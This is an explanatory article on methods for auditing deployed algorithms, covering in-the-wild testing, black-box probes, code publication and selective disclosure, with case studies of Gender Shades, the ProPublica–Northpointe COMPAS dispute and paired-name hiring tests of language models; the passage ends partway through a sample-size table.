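# Black-box, in-the-wild and publication-based testing of deployed algorithms: what each method reveals and what it cannot

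## Four ways to assess a deployed algorithm

Algorithm auditing is the systematic study of how an automated system behaves, usually by people who neither built it nor run it. The method comes from social science. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development ran tests to detect racial discrimination by landlords and sellers. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed similar tests for search engines, shops and video sites. The field has grown quickly since. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of systems in public use. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 audits of online platforms alone, which focused heavily on the United States, other Western countries and the English language.

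The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) defines an algorithm as a finite sequence of well-defined instructions that a computer can carry out. A deployed algorithm is one already applied to real people or situations. It rarely works alone. YouTube uses one algorithm to moderate videos and another to recommend them, and in many offices a clerk or a judge makes the final decision on what the software suggests. Bandy therefore defines an algorithmic system as any arrangement of people and machines in which at least one algorithm has influence.

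The owner of a deployed algorithm is the company or public body that runs it and controls who may examine it. Ownership is sometimes split, as when a firm sells face-analysis software to developers who build it into their own products. The assessor is whoever tests the system, such as an academic, a reporter, a regulator or an auditor hired by the owner. The people affected are those the system makes decisions about, and they are often not its customers, as with a job applicant who does not choose the employer's screening software.

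People ask two questions about a deployed algorithm. The first is whether it is biased, meaning that it treats one group worse than another or makes more errors that disadvantage that group. The second is whether anyone is accountable for it and must explain its decisions, correct them or accept the consequences. Evidence of bias helps to establish accountability but does not guarantee it. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes an audit as a source of information that others, such as citizens' groups, must then understand and use.

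An airline case from before the web shows that the public can know about an algorithm's bias without having any power over its owner. American Airlines' reservation system, SABRE, listed flights from many carriers on travel agents' screens, and staff tuned the ranking to favour American's own flights, some of them much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The company's president, Robert Crandall, openly told Congress that American had built the system to gain this advantage. A 1984 rule, which Sandvig and colleagues recount, gave the public some power by requiring the owners of all such systems to disclose their current ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked.

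### The four methods

The methods open to outsiders differ mainly in who chooses the system's inputs and who sees its outputs. An assessor with less control over the inputs and less access to the outputs has to rely more on what others report.

In-the-wild testing assesses a system from the decisions it makes about real people or situations while in use. The inputs come from ordinary use, and the assessor sees the outputs afterwards, in court files, records that an agency hands over or data that users donate. This method covers the cases that matter, in the mix in which they occur, but the assessor has to trust the records. A file may omit cases, and a column headed "fraud" may record only an inspector's suspicion. People who agree to share their data may also differ from people who refuse.

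In black-box probing, the assessor chooses or invents inputs, sends them to the system and compares the outputs, without seeing inside. One common form is the paired test, in which two inputs differ only in the attribute under study, such as the name on a job application. Another uses sock-puppet accounts, which are fake user accounts that researchers run to record what a platform shows them. In a 2013 study that Bandy describes, Sweeney ran 2,184 Google searches for people's names and found that advertisements suggesting an arrest tended to appear beside names associated with Black people. The assessor needs no records from the system's owner, but has to trust that the system handles a test like any other case. An owner who recognises the tester can make the system behave better during the test. The software may also change without notice between queries.

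Publication for replication means releasing enough of a system's code, parameters (the numbers a model has learned) and data for outsiders to rerun or rebuild it. They can then test it with any input on their own machines, but they have to trust that the released version matches the one in service. Reddit, a discussion site, published its code but withheld a part called "vote fuzzing" because spammers could have used it to cheat the rankings.

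In selective disclosure, the owner releases chosen information about a system's risks or test results but keeps the system private. The owner picks the inputs, sees all the outputs and decides which to report. Readers can check whether the disclosure is internally consistent and compare it with information from other sources. Otherwise, they must trust the owner about which tests it ran, what the results were and what it left out. Diakopoulos argues that the value of an internal audit depends on the power and independence of the unit that carries it out, and that a product team testing its own work is doing something closer to an "evaluation".

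Each method requires some level of access, ranging from outputs alone to individual records, code, parameters or internal documents. Researchers disagree about whether outputs alone are enough to assess an algorithm.

### An earlier list of five designs

Bandy and the Ada Lovelace Institute both built on a list of five audit designs that Sandvig and colleagues drew up in 2014. The list sorts audits by technique, so some designs fall under more than one of the four methods.

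A code audit examines the program itself. If the owner has published the code and enough else to run it, this is called publication for replication. In a source-code audit, the owner instead lets a chosen inspector, usually under an agreement, check that the code does what the owner says, and everyone else relies on the inspector's report. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that reading code would reveal much. They argued that no program will contain an explicit instruction to discriminate by race, and that a harmful pattern may arise only when the code runs on particular data. Expert programmers who read part of Reddit's ranking code still disagreed publicly about what it did, and some resorted to running data through it to find out. Size is another obstacle. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that individual engineers in large companies rarely understand how all parts of a platform operate. Only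 two of the 21 discrimination audits in Bandy's review worked from code.

A user survey is a form of in-the-wild testing that asks people what a platform has shown them or, with their consent, collects their searches and results. Answers that rely on memory can be very inaccurate. Sandvig and colleagues cite survey research in which self-reports had error rates as high as 50% when compared with measured behaviour.

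In a scraping audit, a script sends repeated requests to a platform and stores the replies, without acting as a user would. This is a probe if the researcher picks the queries, but it is closer to observation in the wild if the script only gathers decisions that are already public. Sock-puppet audits, in which programs pose as users, are always probes. A crowdsourced audit uses hired people or volunteers instead of programs. If they type searches scripted by a researcher, this is also a probe, but a browser extension that records what they see in ordinary use yields in-the-wild data. Sandvig and colleagues thought crowdsourcing was the most promising of the five designs, partly because they expected that US computer-crime law, as it stood in 2014, would put researchers at legal risk for running automated accounts but not a paid human who did the same thing by hand.

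The list excludes selective disclosure. Sandvig and colleagues explained in a footnote that they had left out any design that involved surveying the platform, since a company that was breaking the law would be unlikely to admit it. Ten years later, Urman and colleagues included a category for "platform-led" studies, which companies conduct on themselves. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in a survey also called *Auditing Algorithms*, define an audit more narrowly as repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output, which covers little besides probes.

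### Measuring a difference between groups

Most claims of bias rest on comparing rates. Suppose a lender uses software that rejects applicants it predicts will default, and two groups of 100 people apply.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 60 |
| Would repay, but refused | 8 | 15 |
| Would default | 20 | 40 |
| Would default, but approved | 4 | 8 |
| Approved in all | 76 | 53 |
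| **Selection rate** | 76% | 53% |
| **Impact ratio** | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| **False positive rate** | 10% | 25% |
| **False negative rate** | 20% | 20% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, here a loan. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, here 53/76, or 0.70. The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the system flags. The lender's software predicts default, so in group B the rate is 15 out of the 60 who would have repaid. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses, which is 8 of 40 in group B.

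These measures can give conflicting results. If the software had made errors at group A's rates in both groups, it would have approved 62 people in group B, for an impact ratio of 0.82. The remaining difference would come from the larger number of defaulters in group B. Whether a lender may pass such a difference on to applicants is a moral and legal question that measuring rates cannot answer. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* says that no single criterion is both necessary and sufficient for fairness, and warns against treating a passed test as a certificate of fairness.

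The measures also require different evidence. Anyone with a list of decisions and each person's group can calculate selection rates and impact ratios. Error rates require knowing what was true, which auditors call ground truth, and a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Black-Box Testing and Auditing of Bias in ADM Systems* (2024), a guide to testing automated decision-making (ADM), treats the need for ground truth as one limit on an investigator's choice of test.

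In American hiring, an impact ratio below 0.8 has long served as a warning of discrimination under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. In June 2026, according to the employment-law firm NT Lakis, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the guidelines' framework is inconsistent with Title VII, the federal statute on job discrimination, and the government's personnel office removed the guidelines from its own regulations, effective July 31. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, has sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The official agenda projected a final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The ratio can still be calculated and used as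 a measure, whatever legal weight it keeps.

### Correlation, cause and realistic conditions

An impact ratio of 0.70 indicates a correlation between group and outcome. The lender's software might use group membership directly, or it might use postcode, income or length of employment, any of which can differ between groups. A researcher can seldom tell which from a set of past decisions. Sandvig and colleagues make the same point about user surveys and scraping. If a disadvantaged group receives worse search results, many things could have caused this, because the researcher has not manipulated any variables or randomly assigned anyone.

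An experiment gives better evidence of a cause by changing one factor and holding the others constant. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes a study by Ayres and Siegelman in which 38 testers visited about 150 car dealerships in pairs that differed in race or gender. Each pair bargained for the same model at the same dealership. The testers were of similar age and education, wore similar clothes, drove similar rented cars and followed a script. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. Software is easier to test this way than a car dealer because a researcher can send the same application thousands of times, changing only the name, without variation in testers' behavior affecting the results.

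Even so, it is debatable what a paired test measures. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious CVs that were identical except for the name, and the white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. But a name can suggest class as well as race, and employers may just prefer familiar names. Matching the CVs also removes many of the differences through which discrimination operates. CVs in a pair shared the same neighbourhood, which real Black and white applicants frequently would not, so the test probably understated how much irrelevant traits affect callbacks. *Testing discrimination in practice* interprets most such studies as tests of blindness, which check whether a decision maker uses the sensitive attribute directly. A system can pass such a test and still reject most of one group because of their postcodes.

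A result can also fail to carry over from the test to ordinary use. Ecological validity is how closely test conditions match the conditions in which the system is used. In-the-wild testing has high ecological validity almost by definition. Probes vary in how well they imitate real use. A sock-puppet account that watches videos on a timer at best approximates a teenager with a phone, and Diakopoulos ranks data that real people donate from their feeds above data from simulated users for this reason. But donated data gives the researcher less control. It reflects all the differences between the donors, so the researcher again has to explain a correlation. Field experiments such as the car study seek some control and some ecological validity by running a controlled comparison on the real decision maker, who must not know that a test is under way.

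### Gender Shades and its follow-up

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known probe of a commercial AI product, illustrates most of these points. It tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled photographed faces "male" or "female". The assessors reached all three products the way customers did, through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another and receive answers. None of the companies published accuracy figures for the task on existing test sets.

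Buolamwini and Gebru examined two of those sets and found that people with lighter skin made up 79.6% and 86.2% of the subjects. They therefore built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose for the high share of women in their parliaments and the range of skin colour. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which Buolamwini and Gebru then split into lighter and darker halves.

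In tests in April and May 2017, the products had overall error rates of 6.3% (Microsoft), 10.0% (Face++) and 12.1% (IBM). For darker-skinned women the rates were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7% respectively, while for lighter-skinned men none exceeded 0.8%. The widest gap between these two groups was 34.4 percentage points, at IBM. Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which strictly would be the share of a product's "female" or "male" labels that were wrong. Their other figures fit a simpler definition, the share of a group's faces that the product mislabelled: darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the subjects and accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors.

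Buolamwini and Gebru chose the inputs, but this was not a paired test, because two politicians differ in far more than skin colour. Picture quality was a rival explanation, since the European portraits tended to be sharper. They checked it by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and skin types varied most. There Microsoft's product made no mistakes on men or on lighter-skinned women but mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women. This is strong evidence that picture quality does not fully explain the errors, but it does not establish skin colour as the cause. They acknowledged that darker skin might be associated with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were scarce in the companies' training data.

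Official portraits are easy to classify because the light is steady, the pose is fixed and the sitter is willing, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday pictures. They could not see how customers used the labels, so the study measured a flaw in one component but not how many people that flaw had harmed.

For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three products on the same portraits in August 2018. Bandy classifies the original study as a scrape and the follow-up as a "carrier puppet" audit, in which effects may pass on to end users, but both were black-box tests of the same design. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the best- and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points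 to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, while IBM's halved to 16.7. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, mislabelled 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women.

IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women in its own replica of the test, far below the 16.97% found in the follow-up. The company had counted only answers that its software gave with more than 99% confidence. A reader who saw only IBM's figure would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

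Outsiders could not tell what the vendors had changed. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, said in MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems* that the new model used half a million images of balanced types and a different underlying neural network, and that the work had already taken roughly eight months. The researchers sent the companies their results only in December 2017, so IBM had probably begun some of the work before it saw them. Public naming plausibly hastened the fixes, and the poor results of Amazon and Kairos fit that account. But nobody had tested those two in 2017, so their progress cannot be compared with that of the named companies.

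The improvement was also narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) reports a later test in which the gender-classification gap between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women was 0.25 points for Microsoft, 0.50 for Amazon, and 19.10 for Clarifai, which neither earlier audit had covered. Companies that had fixed the disparity in gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly tested them, still had large disparities on other tasks.

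Microsoft stopped offering gender classification to new customers in June 2022 and gave existing customers until June 30, 2023 to stop using it. In *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, it cited the risk that customers would misuse the labels to stereotype people or deny them services. IBM no longer makes facial recognition or analysis software, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. The League, which Buolamwini founded, has stopped distributing the portraits because European data-protection law now covers many of them. It offers the products' original outputs instead, so other researchers can re-examine the 2017 results but cannot get the photographs from the League to test newer systems.

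## COMPAS: judging a secret risk score from court records

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a person in the criminal justice system is to offend again. The American company Northpointe, now trading as equivant, developed it in 1996, according to equivant's *Behind-the-Scenes*, and sells it to public agencies. The company keeps the formula secret, and outsiders cannot submit invented defendants to the tool the way Buolamwini and Gebru sent photographs to IBM. Outsiders have had to work from the scores real defendants received and what the courts later recorded about those defendants.

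### The scores and their users

In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer the COMPAS questionnaire when they arrive in jail. Its 137 items cover past arrests, schooling, work, drug use and family. Staff fill in some of them from criminal records. The software combines some of the answers into raw scores, then compares each raw score with those of a local population to give a number from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Each pretrial defendant in Broward received at least three scores, which rated the risk of any new offence (recidivism), of a violent offence and of failing to appear in court.

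Critics have often described COMPAS as a formula with 137 inputs. In its *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018), equivant objected that most of the items measure needs, such as treatment, and play no part in the risk scores. The violence score uses at most 26 of the items, plus two measures of age.

equivant's *Practitioner’s Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019) describes a software suite for pretrial services, jails, probation, prisons and parole. Broward mainly uses the scores to decide whom to release before trial. Some Wisconsin judges see them at sentencing. In *Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a challenge to that practice on the ground that the score was only advisory, but it required sentencing reports to warn that the company had withheld how it weighs the factors. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice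 Risk Scoring*, see a practical problem with treating a secret score as advice. A judge who does not know how much weight the tool gives to age or past crimes cannot easily adjust the result for something it omits, such as a new drug treatment programme.

### ProPublica's study

In May 2016, four journalists at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported that COMPAS scores were biased against Black defendants. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) told the story through individual defendants, and a companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, explained the method. The journalists chose Broward because it is a large county that used COMPAS before trial, in a state with strong open-records laws.

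The sheriff's office answered a public records request with the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica dropped assessments made at parole, probation or other stages, which left 11,757 pretrial defendants.

To find out what these people had done next, the reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, dated up to April 1, 2016, from the county clerk's website. They matched the records to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth, and used jail and prison records to determine when each person had been free. Misspelled names and wrong birth dates caused some people to be matched with someone else's record. ProPublica found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases.

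For most of its analysis, ProPublica defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, the period Northpointe's guide gives for the score. It excluded traffic tickets, arrests for missing a court date, and later charges for crimes committed before the assessment.

To count false positives, ProPublica first had to decide which scores on the ten-point scale counted as a prediction of reoffending. It drew the line between low and medium, so it treated anyone with a 5 or above as flagged. It cited a passage in Northpointe's guide saying that medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies than low ones. After removing people with less than two years of follow-up, it had 7,214 defendants, of whom the sheriff's office had classified 3,696 as Black and 2,454 as white.

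| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| **False positive rate** | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| **False negative rate** | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| **Share of flagged people rearrested** | 63% | 59% |

Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among people who were rearrested, white defendants were far more likely to have had a low score. The choice of cut-off does not explain the gap in false positives, which remained when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above. The false positive rates were then 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

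ProPublica also ran a regression, a statistical model, to estimate how race was related to the scores of 6,172 defendants while holding constant their age, sex, past crimes, seriousness of charge and later recidivism. It reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) reported an error in the data that ProPublica had published three years earlier. ProPublica had kept people assessed after April 1, 2014 only if they had been rearrested, although it could not have followed any of them for two years. This wrongly added 998 recidivists and raised the apparent recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Removing them lowers the share of flagged defendants who were rearrested to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants. The false positive rates do not change, because they count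 only people without a new arrest, and the false negative rates barely change. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. Northpointe had used the same files in its rebuttal without spotting the error, and Barenstein could find it only because ProPublica had released the data.

### Northpointe's reply, and why both sides could be right

Northpointe rejected the conclusion and pointed to a different row of the table. Of the people COMPAS flagged, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again, so a flag indicated roughly the same likelihood of rearrest for both groups. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the predicted outcome, and predictive parity means that PPV is equal across groups. A related property, calibration, means that each score corresponds to the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Flores, Bechtel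 and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, checked calibration in the Broward data, found that COMPAS had it, and accused ProPublica of faulty statistics.

The two sides had divided the same counts by different totals. ProPublica calculated the share of people not rearrested who had been flagged. Northpointe calculated the share of flagged people who had not been rearrested, which was 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants. ProPublica's measure matters to a defendant who will not reoffend and wants to know the chance of being wrongly flagged, while Northpointe's matters to a judge who knows the score but not what the defendant will do.

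Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a tool cannot in general satisfy both sides. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p reoffend. A tool with a false negative rate of FNR correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) people. These make up a share PPV of everyone flagged, so for each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people flagged wrongly. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the N × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

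FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the tool has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 300 of them, and since they are 60% of everyone flagged, it must also flag 200 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.40. In the second group, 400 people reoffend. The tool flags 240 of them and 160 of the 600 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.27. People who do not reoffend are therefore 1.5 times as likely to be flagged in the first group, even though the PPV and false negative rate are the same in both.

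In ProPublica's data, the recidivism rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With rates that far apart, any tool with equal PPVs must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates or both, unless its flags are never wrong. But the formula alone does not determine the size of each gap. If COMPAS had missed the same share of Black reoffenders as of white ones (48%), with everything else unchanged, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 33%. It was 45% because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. A single cut-off usually has this effect, since a larger share of the group with the higher recidivism rate scores above it.

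The PPVs and error rates cannot all be equal across races, so Chouldechova compares the options. One is to equalise the PPVs and the false positive rates, but then the tool would have to miss around 70% of Black reoffenders. Another is to let the PPVs differ, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each race. Chouldechova thinks this may sometimes be preferable, because even a small difference in PPV allows the error rates to be much closer. However, the same label would then indicate a different likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants.

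Which measure should take priority depends partly on what officials do with the score. Chouldechova considers a simple rule under which flagged people get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups equals the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's rates and a ten-month gap between the penalties, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about two months more on average than their white counterparts. If a high score instead led to a place in a support programme, being flagged could be an advantage.

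COMPAS fails Northpointe's own standard when men are compared with women. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, against 47.5% of women with the same rating. A judge who read the label the same way for both would overestimate women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward did not use it.

### Inferring the formula from its outputs

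These error rates don't show how COMPAS calculates a score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the calculation from ProPublica's data, supplemented with probation records. They began with Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which gives the violence score as a weighted sum but does not disclose the weights. The score falls with age and age at first arrest, and rises with a history of violence, a history of breaking rules such as probation conditions, and problems with work and education.

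If that description were exact, each extra year of age would lower the score by the same amount. Rudin and colleagues looked for people whose first arrest was the current one and who had no other known risk factors. These people should have the lowest possible score for their age, so they should form a straight lower edge on a graph of score against age. The edge was sharp but bent, and in the preprint Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) estimated that the raw violence score falls by 0.205 a year up to about age 22, by 0.070 a year until about 35 and by 0.025 a year after 48.

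The inference depends on the data including, at most ages, someone with the lowest value on every component. The researchers had data on all four items in the criminal involvement component and eight of the nine in the violence component, but on none of the 12 work and education items or the 10 substance abuse items. They acknowledged that only COMPAS's designers could verify their hypotheses.

Northpointe's reply partly confirmed the result. Its researchers, Jackson and Mendoza, wrote that the guide's formula was an informal description for practitioners and that how the company transforms variables was beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues pointed out in their rejoinder that the "informal description" was an equation, which a practitioner or reporter could easily have taken literally.

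The preprint says that ProPublica's regression assumed a straight-line effect of age, but the model ProPublica published sorts people into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). The 2020 version says only that ProPublica's assumption about age does not match the data. That objection still applies to the bands, because a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old fall into the same one although their scores differ. Since race and age are correlated in this data, some of that difference can appear in the model as an effect of race.

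To test more directly whether COMPAS depends on race, Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimated age curve from each general recidivism score and trained several models to predict what remained, with and without the defendant's race. Including race barely improved the predictions, reducing the typical error of one of the best models from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. This does not show that COMPAS ignores race, because they could not see the answers about jobs, education and drugs, which they expected to correlate strongly with race.

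Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, so a formula can produce a gap in error rates between Black and white defendants without using race. They consider the gap poor evidence of bias because it doesn't account for age or criminal history. Chouldechova had tried to account for both. Among people who did not reoffend, she found that the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, past crimes and type of charge. The adjustment assumed a linear effect of age, so part of the remaining difference may come from a nonlinear effect.

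Their attempt to measure the role of criminal history shows how easily this kind of reconstruction can go wrong. They first found only a weak relationship between past crimes and the general score, and suggested that COMPAS might rely more on signs of poverty. Northpointe then said that COMPAS counts arrests, while they had counted charges. When they redid the analysis with arrests, a clearer relationship began to appear.

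The records also contained scores that looked wrong. One man whose history included cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery of a pregnant woman received a 1, the lowest possible score. Risk factors missing from the records could explain a score that seems too high, but not one that seems too low, because according to the guide only age and age at first arrest can reduce a score. Rudin and colleagues suspected that staff had entered data incorrectly or omitted it, but could not check. An error can be hard to challenge even for the person it harms. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole, later found a mistake on his COMPAS form but could not show that it had changed his score, because he did not know the formula.

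### Arrests, offences and the effect of the decision itself

All these analyses treat a new arrest as a new offence. *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010), an earlier study commissioned to check the tool in Broward, did the same. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many people counted as non-reoffenders may have reoffended without being caught.

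This matters more when police catch a larger share of offenders in one group than in another. For example, a tool might flag 60% of reoffenders and 20% of everyone else in two groups of 1,000, where half of each group reoffends. If police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in the first group and 40% in the second, regardless of their scores, an assessor working from arrests would calculate false positive rates of 27% and 35%, although the true rate is 20% in both. The assessor would also calculate a PPV of 60% in the first group and 30% in the second, although the true PPV is 75% in both.

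On the same assumptions, if Broward's police caught Black offenders more readily than white ones, the true gap in false positive rates would be wider than ProPublica reported. Northpointe's parity would also be misleading, because flagged Black defendants would have reoffended less often than flagged white defendants despite equal rearrest rates. Wrongful arrests would add a different kind of error. Court records alone are not enough to determine how large these effects were.

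Court decisions also affect the outcomes used to judge the score. Detaining a high-scoring defendant removes most opportunities to reoffend. ProPublica allowed for this by not counting time in custody towards the two years, but its tables then left out people who were held for much of the period and had no new arrest. It also could not correct for what happened after release. If a high score leads to supervision that prevents someone from reoffending, that person counts as a false positive even if the original prediction was sound. Closer supervision may instead lead officers to notice more offences, which makes the score look more accurate than it was.

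The size of the scores' effect on Broward's judges is uncertain. Barenstein cites work by Cowgill that used the same data and found a non-trivial effect at the boundaries between risk classes. Defendants who score 4 and 5 should be similar, so a jump in how courts treat them suggests that the labels "low" and "medium" themselves influence decisions. Barenstein did not know whether Cowgill had corrected the error in the data. Even a sound estimate at the boundary would reveal little about the score's effect on a defendant with a 9, because nobody observed that defendant's outcome without the score.

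Barenstein called ProPublica's files perhaps the most widely used data in research on algorithmic fairness. Researchers have also run simulated audits on recidivism data. Studies that reuse such data rely on its arrest labels.

### Later versions

The Broward results describe one county's use of COMPAS in 2013 and 2014. According to Rudin and colleagues, the county was making pretrial decisions with a score designed for parole. Northpointe has since changed its pretrial tools. A 2019 Stanford Law School factsheet, which the company's research department reviewed, reports that Northpointe designed a points-based assessment for California in 2018 and that its revised pretrial scale, PRRS-II, no longer uses age at assessment. Rudin and colleagues found that age was the most important factor in the older scores, so their age curve and ProPublica's error rates may not hold for the new scale.

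The company has also become somewhat more open. In 2020 Jackson and Mendoza wrote that every agency using the tools already had full access to the variables and scoring logic, though the people scored did not. Rudin and colleagues understood from the exchange that Northpointe was trying to make the model public under a patent. Later, equivant introduced COMPAS-R Core, a shorter version. The company says customers had asked for clear, easily explained item weights, and it calls the new version its most transparent tool. Its announcement does not include the weights or any error rates by race. It is unclear how many agencies use each version in 2026.

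Other prediction tools are still entering the justice system with little public evidence. Michigan's corrections department scheduled a December 1, 2026 pilot of a new system for classifying prisoners, built with the non-profit Recidiviz. Officials expect it to predict violence about 30% more accurately than the current method, but they did not explain in their announcement how they calculated that figure (Cartwright, 2026, *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*).

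## Language models tested with invented applicants

Outsiders can easily test a large language model with invented job applicants, whereas they could not send invented defendants to COMPAS. Such a model is a program trained on large amounts of text to reply to the text it receives, and the companies that make the leading models sell access by the request. Recruitment platforms use these models to screen candidates, so researchers have adapted a test that economists long used on human recruiters.

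In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters tested 108 large US companies with fictitious job applications. They chose up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each company, each in a different county, and sent most vacancies four pairs of applications. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Software assigned schools, past jobs and other details at random. The companies received 83,643 applications and responded within 30 days to 25.1% of those with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

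Discrimination varied widely between companies. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues classed 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should be wrong about no more than 5% of the companies it flags. Men and women had similar contact rates overall, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

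### The procedure for a language model

The tester chooses a task and a prompt (the text that goes to the model), writes applicant profiles, makes copies that differ in one attribute, sends each copy separately and compares the answers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and to answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether to invite the candidate to a phone screen. They took 6,006 real US job postings and wrote four profiles for each, with schools, past employers and dates. They made two copies of each profile, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name, which gave 24,024 pairs for every model.

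This design is stricter than the experiment on employers in one respect. Two identical CVs would make a recruiter suspicious, so Kline and colleagues had to vary the applications in each pair at random and rely on large numbers to even out the differences. A model that handles each request separately has no record of the first CV when it receives the second, so the two can be identical except for the detail being tested.

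A tester must also decide how often to repeat a request. Most models have a setting called temperature, which controls the randomness in their choice of words. Gao and colleagues set it to zero, which makes a model's answers nearly repeatable, and asked once. Others leave some randomness in and ask the same question many times. Repetition averages out the randomness but adds no new names or profiles, so a thousand requests about Emily and Lakisha measure precisely how a model treats those two names but reveal little about how it treats white and Black applicants in general.

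### How many applicants a test needs

Suppose a tester wants to detect a gap of 2 points in selection rates. The tester accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap when none exists (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting one that does (80% power). If the two groups get different profiles, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / g²

where p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates and g is the gap. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance and power. With rates of 50% and 48%, n is about 9,800 per group, or 19,600 requests.

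Pairing cuts this sharply. A strong applicant gets a "yes" under either name and a weak one gets a "no" under either, so these pairs add nothing to the gap. Only pairs with different decisions do. If they make up a share s of all pairs, the number of pairs needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s − g²) / g²

If 10% of pairs get different decisions, with 6% favouring one group and 4% the other, the tester needs about 1,950 pairs, or 3,900 requests, to detect the difference between the groups.

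| Design | To detect a 2-point gap | To detect a 1-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, selection rate near 50% | 9,800 per group | 39,200 per group |
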